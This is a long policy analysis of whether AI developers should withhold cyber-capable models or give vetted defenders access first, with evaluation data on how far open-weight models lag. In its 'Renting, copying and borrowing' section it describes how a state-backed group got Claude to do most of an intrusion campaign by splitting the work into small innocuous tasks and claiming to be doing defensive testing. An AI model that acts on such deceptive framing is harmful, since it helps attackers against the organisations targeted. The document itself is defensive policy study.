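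Classifiers take time to develop because every setting involves a trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing honest work. If a thousand of a million security requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones lets through 10 malicious requests and blocks 49,950 honest ones. Making it less strict would let through more of both. A better classifier that still caught 99% but wrongly blocked only 1% would stop 9,990 honest requests. That improvement can be slow. Amodei has said that Anthropic's biological classifiers still block a significant amount of harmless work despite months of effort.

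Developers can do part of this work while withholding their most dangerous model. In April, Anthropic planned to test and refine its new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model first. One advantage of delaying for this reason is that good classifiers keep hindering attackers after the delay ends. But they do nothing against someone running a stolen copy or an open-weight model of similar ability. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and testing. That is true of each developer's own model, but an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

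### What holding Mythos back cost

In a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on October 21, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He said that by waiting, the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He also claimed that many companies had secured their systems in the meantime, though he admitted that Anthropic could have run the process better.

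thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints the whole reply. The blogger accepts that the decisions Amodei listed were costly, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the company's hand in several cases. Amodei put no figure on the lost revenue or on the number of companies that secured their systems. His claim about the lead is at least plausible, since another developer's model had overtaken Mythos Preview on one set of expert-level cyber tasks by the end of April.

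If no outside partner had the model before April 7, his dates mean that Anthropic kept it to itself for five to nine weeks, depending on when in February it was ready. Staged access then lasted another nine weeks.

### A hold that the developer controls

Critics reply that a company shouldn't be the sole judge of its own restraint. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter, points out that Anthropic decides when its security work is good enough and that the company's own documents are the only evidence for the training delay. In late October, the company described that delay to investors as a business risk. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. On November 30, eleven days after its stock-market debut, the company presented the same delay as responsible leadership.

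Publicity may well have helped Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But Tech Trenches concedes that it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock that day and index funds had to buy it. The timing is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's account of its sacrifice. Defenders can use the extra weeks whatever the company's motives were, though, so the timing is weak evidence about whether the hold helped them.

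The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, although it applies more to the training delay than to a hold on release. Outsiders can't see when a training run was supposed to start, but they can see which models are on sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos in April. Customers still can't check whether a company is holding back a finished model to improve its classifiers or to launch at a more profitable time.

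Competition makes it less likely that a developer will hold a model back for too long. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits will soon lose sales to a rival. The same pressure can also end a useful delay before defenders are ready. A developer acting alone can't prevent that, because a competitor may release a similar model with weaker safeguards.

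A better answer is to have someone outside Anthropic check its decision to hold back a model. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a federal law requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators, including some from the research group METR, work inside the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes this but says that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Anthropic still decides when its own holds begin and end.

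### What the argument needs

Holding back a model delays an attacker by the length of the hold or by the time the attacker would need to get a comparable model without the release, whichever is shorter. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The four-month hold from February to June was shorter than that, but it would not have delayed an attacker who stole the model or got unauthorized access to it, as one group reportedly did on the day Anthropic announced it.

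The restriction on Mythos's full cyber abilities has lasted more than four months, and the argument for it has weakened. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. If that's right, continuing to restrict models about as capable as the original Mythos does little to stop anyone who can run GLM-5.3. Restricting later versions still makes sense to the extent that they are better.

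Defenders must also use the time to get fixes installed. If software makers spend four months writing patches that hospitals and small firms don't install, the delay will have given attackers a longer list of known weaknesses to exploit.

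## The case for giving defenders access first

Supporters and critics of delay mostly argue about when a model should be released. Others think it matters more who gets access first. Defenders may benefit more from a two-month delay during which they can use the model than from a year-long delay during which nobody can.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call this approach differential access in *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article. They coined the term in a May 2025 report, eleven months before Project Glasswing. The report proposed "small, trusted coalitions" in which AI developers would help the makers of widely used software test and patch it. Its examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners.

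The "differential" is the gap between what attackers and defenders can do with AI. A developer can widen it in defenders' favor by managing access, which keeps a dangerous capability away from attackers for a while. Governments and companies can also promote access by getting defensive tools to organizations that would not otherwise use them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to a quarantine, which gives people time to develop a vaccine but doesn't cure anyone. They complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for promoting access.

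Ee and Kraprayoon would first choose which defenders to help. One option is to start with those who reach the most people, such as cloud providers and managed security firms, which can protect all their customers at once. Another is to start where a break-in would do the most damage, such as in power, water and transport. Somebody then has to turn the model into a tool that a hospital can run without disrupting its work. UPGRADE, a US government programme, is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, and one of its teams is building a digital copy of a hospital's systems for testing. Where an organization has nobody to install such tools, Ee and Kraprayoon would send engineers.

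Proponents of giving defenders access first don't expect the head start to last. They estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best closed ones, and they think other states may build or copy the capability. They also accept that restriction delays a model's benefits, makes its developer's claims hard to check, and divides organizations into those with access and those without. Hiring engineers and adapting tools for hospitals would probably take longer than eight months, so their plan looks more useful for preparing for the next few models than for exploiting one head start.

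### OpenAI's vetted tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Users verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID (Willison, 2026), and the company's models then refuse fewer of their security requests. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that was more permissive and could look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code.

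OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wanted so many people in the programme because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the process over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the programme with Anthropic's much shorter list of organizations.

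The objection is fair when applied to a short, hand-picked list, but OpenAI also decides centrally who gets its most permissive models. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and defenders still have to apply. The main differences from a hand-picked list are that OpenAI has admitted many more people and has promised to judge them by kinds of evidence it has made public.

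By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote one but refused to run it against a named live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy.

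One month after Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos Preview, according to *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders whom Anthropic had left out could therefore apply to OpenAI for a similar model, although OpenAI's first preview was only for those responsible for critical infrastructure.

In August, OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue users get the general-purpose models with fewer filters, for work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Red users get models trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6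 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue access makes almost no difference for these requests because it reduces the filtering around the model, but the model itself still refuses.

This is OpenAI's own test, and it mainly measures willingness. Results on skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the weaker result to shorter, less detailed reports.

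GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, going first to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber risk, one level above its predecessor, and that it found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox. The same article says the model produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, but The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch as describing 948 potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue.

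Since the spring, the top tier has begun to give vetted users a more capable model as well as a more permissive one. In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. In November, it said that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose flagship, on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse. This change makes top-tier access more valuable to both honest researchers and spies.

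### Head starts in months

A few symbols extend the earlier example of a 180-day hold to other dates. Count in months from the day a model is ready. D is the month of its general release without safeguards, S is the month in which a hostile state has a private equivalent, and O is the month in which an equivalent open-weight model appears. The state can use whichever comes first, so it has the capability from month min(S, D, O). Vetted defenders have it from month 0, while other defenders wait until min(D, O). Their head starts over the state are therefore:

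- vetted defenders: min(S, D, O)
- all other defenders: min(S, D, O) − min(D, O)

Under a full hold there are no vetted defenders, so every defender is in the position of "all other defenders". If the developer releases the model immediately, D is 0 and nobody is ahead or behind. The table gives the results for a general release in month 4 and an open-weight equivalent in month 6.

| State has its own equivalent | Vetted defenders | All other defenders (everyone, under a full hold) | Everyone, under immediate release |
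|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Month 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Month 8 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

A full hold gives no defender a head start on the state, because the state can use the model on the day it is released, like everyone else. Continuing to hold a model back after an open-weight equivalent appears also achieves nothing, since both sides then have the open model. Staged access is at least as good as a full hold in every row.

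Whether staged access is better than immediate release depends on S, the time the state needs to get an equivalent model. If it needs at least four months, staged access puts vetted defenders ahead of the state without leaving anyone else behind it. If it needs two, vetted defenders get a two-month lead, but other defenders fall two months behind. If the state already has an equivalent, staged access only keeps vetted defenders from falling behind, and the critics are right that everyone else would be better off with an immediate release.

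Whether the middle case is worth it depends on who does the repairs. Suppose that vetted defenders do a share w of the repair work that matters, and that being a month ahead is worth as much as being a month behind costs. When S is less than D and no open equivalent appears before D, staged access beats immediate release if

w × S > (1 − w) × (D − S), which simplifies to w > 1 − S/D.

If the model is released in month 4 and a state needs two months, vetted defenders must do more than half of the work. If the state needs only one month, they must do more than three quarters. They may well do that much for browsers and operating systems, because a handful of companies write the fixes for everybody. Custom software at a bank or hospital is different because a vendor like Microsoft can't fix it.

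Against criminals without a model of their own, vetted defenders are four months ahead in all three rows, and other defenders are level.

These calculations also assume that vetted defenders get the model on the first day. Glasswing's partners apparently waited five to nine weeks. That wait would have used up more than half, and perhaps all, of their head start over a state two months behind.

### When access changes the dates

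So far S and O have been fixed, but the developer's choices can move both.

Staged access can help a state directly by giving it more people to steal from. Suppose a state would need eight months to build an equivalent model, but its spies gain access through a partner in month 1. In the example above, the vetted defenders' head start falls from four months to one, and other defenders, who would have got access at the same time as the state, get it three months later. If each partner independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a spy in, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200 and 95% with 3,000.

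A programme as large as OpenAI's therefore can't rely on keeping every spy out, so it has to catch misuse quickly. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, because the company can watch the account and close it. OpenAI monitors use of its Daybreak models and, since September 1, has required individual members to log in with hardware security keys. It also strongly encourages users of its coding tool to turn on a feature that reviews risky actions before the model takes them.

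A general release, even with safeguards, can bring forward the arrival of an open-weight equivalent. Rivals can copy a stronger model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs. Ee and Kraprayoon consider this method, called distillation, "profoundly difficult to stop." The safeguards should keep most exploits out of those outputs, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, and a rival may be able to copy some of those gains from harmless answers.

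Suppose a developer never releases the full cyber capability beyond vetted defenders, a state needs eight months to match it, and an open equivalent would take 12. The vetted defenders are then eight months ahead of the state, and other defenders are four months behind it. If selling a safeguarded version lets rivals publish an open equivalent in month 7, the vetted defenders' lead over the state shrinks by only one month, and the other defenders draw level with the state. But criminals also get the capability in month 7, five months earlier than they otherwise would. A bank left out of the programme might accept that if it mainly feared spies, but a small business that mainly feared ransomware would not.

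When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, it warned defenders but also showed every government that such a model was possible, which may have led some to spend more on building one. A secret programme would avoid this, but only the few defenders inside it would know to prepare.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study the same choice with a much more detailed model, a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The AI developer moves first by choosing how many weeks a defender will have a new AI model before an attacker gets it. The developer can also choose zero weeks, which is a public release, or an embargo, under which neither gets the AI model. The attacker and defender then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 rounds, each representing a week.

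The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, after which he can attack every week. Once a patch is out, he can also get an exploit by comparing the patched and unpatched code (patch diffing), even if he hasn't found the flaw himself. Each week, each player tries one step on one flaw. His AI model determines his chance of success, except that shipping a finished patch always succeeds.

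A patch protects min(1, 0.11 × t) of all machines t weeks after it ships, so it reaches every machine after about nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this rate on an industry report in which software companies took 63 days on average to fix a flaw. An attack does one unit of damage while nobody has the patch, and proportionally less as more machines get it. Three weeks after the patch ships, for example, it protects 33% of machines and an attack does 0.67 units of damage.

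The defender's welfare starts at zero and falls by the total damage plus a small penalty for each action he takes. The developer cares about this welfare but loses 0.05 units for every week it keeps the model from the attacker. For each possible delay, the researchers worked backwards from the last round to find both players' best strategies, then picked the delay that gave the developer the highest payoff.

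Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so they used a panel of language models to estimate them. They adapted the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert judgements. The "experts" were five characters, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each read the same benchmark results and developers' reports and estimated five rates for each of five models. These are the averages for the two most recent:

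| Chance of success per week | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Writing an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Working back from a patch to an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Writing a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The attacker's specialized skills improved most. His chance of writing an exploit nearly doubled, while the defender's chance of writing a patch rose by about 30%.

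When the attacker and defender had the same model, upgrading both from GPT-4o (released in 2024) to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent but barely changed the defender's welfare, which went from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47, and attacks were about as frequent as when both had GPT-4o. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share.

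With two flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview was to give the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with a public release, this raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The developer lost 1.2 units by waiting, leaving it with a net gain of 2.28. With only one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks.

An embargo withholds the model for all 48 weeks, so attackers and defenders both stay on Opus 4.6 and the developer loses 2.4 units. The paper's plot shows the embargo's payoff as lower than that of giving defenders a 24-week head start.

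### What the game assumes

In the game, an attacker can't get a new model until the developer releases it. Critics of delay deny that this is true in practice. If they are right, an embargo would leave the defender with the older model and the attacker with the newer one.

The paper's rates show roughly how much early access for defenders would matter. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender needs about 10.2 weeks to find the flaw, then write, test and ship the patch. These averages are for a single flaw and leave out the attacker's option of using a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

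| Situation | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release: both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | −3.1 weeks |
| Defender first: attacker still has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | +1.5 weeks |
| Embargo, as in the game: both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | −1.5 weeks |
| Embargo, as critics expect: only the attacker has an equivalent of Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | −6.1 weeks |

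Under the game's assumption, an embargo leaves the defender less far behind than a public release does. If the critics are right about states, an embargo is the worst choice. Giving the defender access first is still no worse for him than a public release, but it helps him only until the state catches up. If the state needs eight weeks, the last 16 weeks of a 24-week head start would cost the developer money without holding the state back.

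The elicited rates are less reliable than the game's mathematics. For each step from one model to the next, Landolt and colleagues tested the rates by solving the game 150 times with random values that varied by as much as the five characters had disagreed. Defender-first access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. But all five characters ran on GPT-5.1 and read the same evidence. If GPT-5.1 misjudges how hard exploits are to write, all five will probably be wrong in the same direction, and the test won't detect the error.

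The rates also don't fully support the paper's explanation that attackers have the advantage because they have fewer steps. The panel estimated that with GPT-4o, an attacker would need about 39 weeks to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender would ship a patch in about 35. The attacker gets ahead only with Claude Opus 4.5. Having fewer steps matters, but the result also depends on the panel's judgement that exploit-writing has improved much faster than patching. That judgement is plausible for Mythos Preview, which was much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting Firefox flaws.

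The recommended length of the head start is less reliable than the recommended order of access. The researchers had no data for setting the penalty for delay, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 for their main results. A higher penalty shortens the best head start. At similar settings, the game's best head start for o4-mini, a much weaker model from 2025, is 25 weeks, twice as long as its one-flaw result for Mythos Preview. Few people would have wanted to hold o4-mini back for half a year. The result is this long partly because the game applies the same penalty for delaying any model, however useful or dangerous that model is.

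Some of the simplifications put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real company can do. Others exaggerate the danger, because the attacker considers only damage and not the cost of an attack. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of simplification and leave safeguards, competition between developers and differences among defenders to future work.

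The game has a single defender, who always gets the model first. This simplification matters most for staged access, where only some defenders get the model early. Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, and everyone who installed the updates benefited. A company outside the programme that wrote its own software had no such help with that code. If a state already had an equivalent model, the company was in the position shown in the last row of the table.

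## How soon states would have the same capability

The value of a head start depends on how long a hostile state needs to match the withheld model. Critics of delay put that time near zero. Estimates based on tests of published Chinese models are about four to seven months, while estimates for models China may have in private range from zero to just under a year.

To get the same capability, a state can build a model, adapt a published one, or steal the weights of a finished one. It can also rent a released service, copy a released model by training on its answers, or get into a restricted service through somebody else's account. Withholding a model does little to stop a state from building, adapting or stealing one, but it obstructs the other three routes.

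### Building, adapting and stealing

A Chinese company needs chips, data and engineers to train its own model, and Anthropic's release date changes none of these. Restricting a model also doesn't keep its existence secret, and knowing about it gives Beijing a reason to fund its own. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, had named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities.

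Adapting an open-weight model is quicker. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, 59 days later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the long and expensive first stage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A state agency that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could have tried similar post-training in private. It would probably have taken longer than Z.ai, which knew the model and had its own training data, but it wouldn't have had to wait for an American release.

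Hardware is less of an obstacle for a government than for a gang. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up lists at least 64 AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla report. Most people who download the model can't run it, but an intelligence service can. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no company near the front of the field, so the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones probably matters most for them.

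Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capabilities and can train away its refusals. The weights are on the developer's servers whether or not the developer sells access, so delaying release doesn't protect them and, if anything, makes them more worth stealing. Delaying the training run does help, and protecting the weights was one of Anthropic's reasons for postponing its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the decision was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one, though this is reassuring only about thefts that Anthropic would have noticed.

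### Renting, copying and borrowing

A hold blocks renting completely, and at least one state-backed group has used a rented model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its commercial coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded, but Claude also gave the operators false information, including login details that didn't work.

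Chinese state hackers could have run DeepSeek on their own computers, but they used Claude, an American service that monitors its users, probably because Claude was much better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The group risked exposure for that advantage, and Anthropic caught it and closed its accounts.

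The case is evidence against the claim that states have no use for American releases. It is weaker evidence about what a hold would have prevented, because Chinese state hackers had been breaking into foreign companies for many years without Claude, and this campaign relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude mainly saved the group labour. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites Anthropic's report and predicts that sophisticated attackers will run more operations like this one, perhaps with swarms of AI agents attacking targets around the world at once. A hold would delay that kind of gain for any state whose own models can't yet provide it.

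Distillation also requires access, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was so far behind at writing exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot trained it on answers from models whose safeguards blocked exploits. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in cyber ability than in overall ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

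Holding back Mythos Preview may have slowed copying, which would explain both results. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6 from February, so rivals had months to learn from it, whereas almost nobody outside Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 appeared just 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Moonshot may not have had time to catch up by any method. Test scores can't establish which explanation is right.

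Borrowed access is the hardest route to judge. One group reportedly got into Mythos through a vendor on the day it was announced, so staged access reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Under a full hold, a state could get in only through the developer's own staff or systems. Even if the developer found and shut down a stolen account, a spy agency that had used it for three weeks without interruption could keep the zero-days it had found, which would stay useful until somebody else found and fixed the same flaws.

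### How AISI measures the lag

For two kinds of test, AISI finds the closed model that scored about the same as an open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates.

One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a compiled file does. Each model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per attempt. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background and little security experience. Only eight normally require more than ten years of experience in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier.

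The other is a set of simulated network attacks. In the best-known one, "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older.

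AISI estimates from these results that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the best closed models. In the network attack, however, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber work even when it was released.

A single missing skill can also stop a model partway through the network test. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long job. A criminal with little training would be stuck there too, but a state team could have one of its own experts do the difficult step and hand the job back to the model. A test of fully autonomous attacks therefore probably overstates how far behind a state with good hackers would be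 if it used this model. The test also makes every model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, because nobody defends the simulated network and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

Spending more on computation can also make up for some of the lag. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals to measure the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also 5.7 months behind closed ones. On that trend, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. But when Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals about ten months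 of progress at the measured rate.

Open models may not improve with extra spending as much as GPT-5.3-Codex did, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that more tokens can't make up for every missing skill. But open models are cheap to try. AISI estimates that a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### After Mythos Preview

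AISI warned that its estimate might not carry over to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both were unusually large jumps in ability. Kimi K3 was the first good test of whether it would. In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leading American models.

The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and records how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder puts the average for the leading American models at 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

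Kimi K3 came closer in the simulated company network. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten runs. The best American models completed it six or seven times. If one in ten were Kimi K3's true success rate, an attacker who tried it on 22 networks as weak as this one would have about a 90% chance of taking over at least one. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and real companies have alarms. Still, a state that wants a way into any of fifty suppliers can tolerate many more failures than one that needs to get into a particular ministry.

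The gap is much smaller for finding flaws than for writing exploits. In June, security researchers told the Wall Street Journal that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). But a few weeks later, a better Chinese model wrote no complete exploits on ExploitBench. A state that already employs skilled exploit writers may get much of what it wants from a model that only finds flaws.

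GLM-5.3 appeared in August, four months and a week after Mythos Preview's announcement. Anthropic later said that it nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, but the research group Epoch AI rated it lower on a broader index of cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. But *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares it with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counting back from the newsletter's date gives late March or April, which would include Mythos Preview and agree with Anthropic.

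The open models did better in two tests from November. In one, the security start-up A Security planted flaws in web applications and gave seven models the same 100 leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and those the magazine names were ordinary commercial models, so the test is weak evidence about Mythos.

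The testing company Vals did include a restricted model. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, reports that a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks in two mock corporate networks, against 81% for the model OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. Vals had the models follow multi-step instructions, which may have helped the weaker model by telling it what to try next.

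For comparison, others have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in general ability. Mozilla's report measured the lag by the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

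| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | April 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber evaluations | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 or earlier | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
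| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, general tasks | 4.4 months |
| Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym | November 2026 | Chinese and American models in general | rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general scores | 93 days |

The cyber estimates agree fairly well given how different the tests are, but several concern the same model, GLM-5.2, so they are less independent than they appear. Amodei's estimate is the longest, but it doesn't contradict the shorter ones because he was describing the upper end of American companies' usual lead.

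### What China may have in private

All the measured lags come from models that outsiders could test. China's government can use any model its companies publish and may have a better one, so these lags are a rough upper limit on its own.

That possibility became more serious in the autumn of 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, told them that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as "strategic assets". A company that removes a capability before release can keep the original model, and Chinese law requires companies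 to help the intelligence services when asked.

Removing dangerous cyber-related data from a model's training may not remove much of its hacking ability. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed such data and still produced a model only a few points below Mythos 5, then about five months old, on an important benchmark. Either the skill came mostly from general improvements in coding, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos Preview, or Moonshot could have made an even better hacking model and chose not to publish it. Either way, a Chinese agency with access to Moonshot's unpublished work would be less than five months behind on that benchmark.

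The new restrictions could also slow other states. If Beijing stops its companies from publishing their best cyber models, Russia and Iran will have to wait longer for a model they can adapt, or ask China for one. Delaying the release of American models can't have this effect by itself.

CSIS gives the widest range, reporting that most assessments say China either already has such capabilities or is slightly less than a year away. This range summarizes other people's judgements from mid-2026 rather than measurements, and because it starts at zero, it can be used to support almost any policy.

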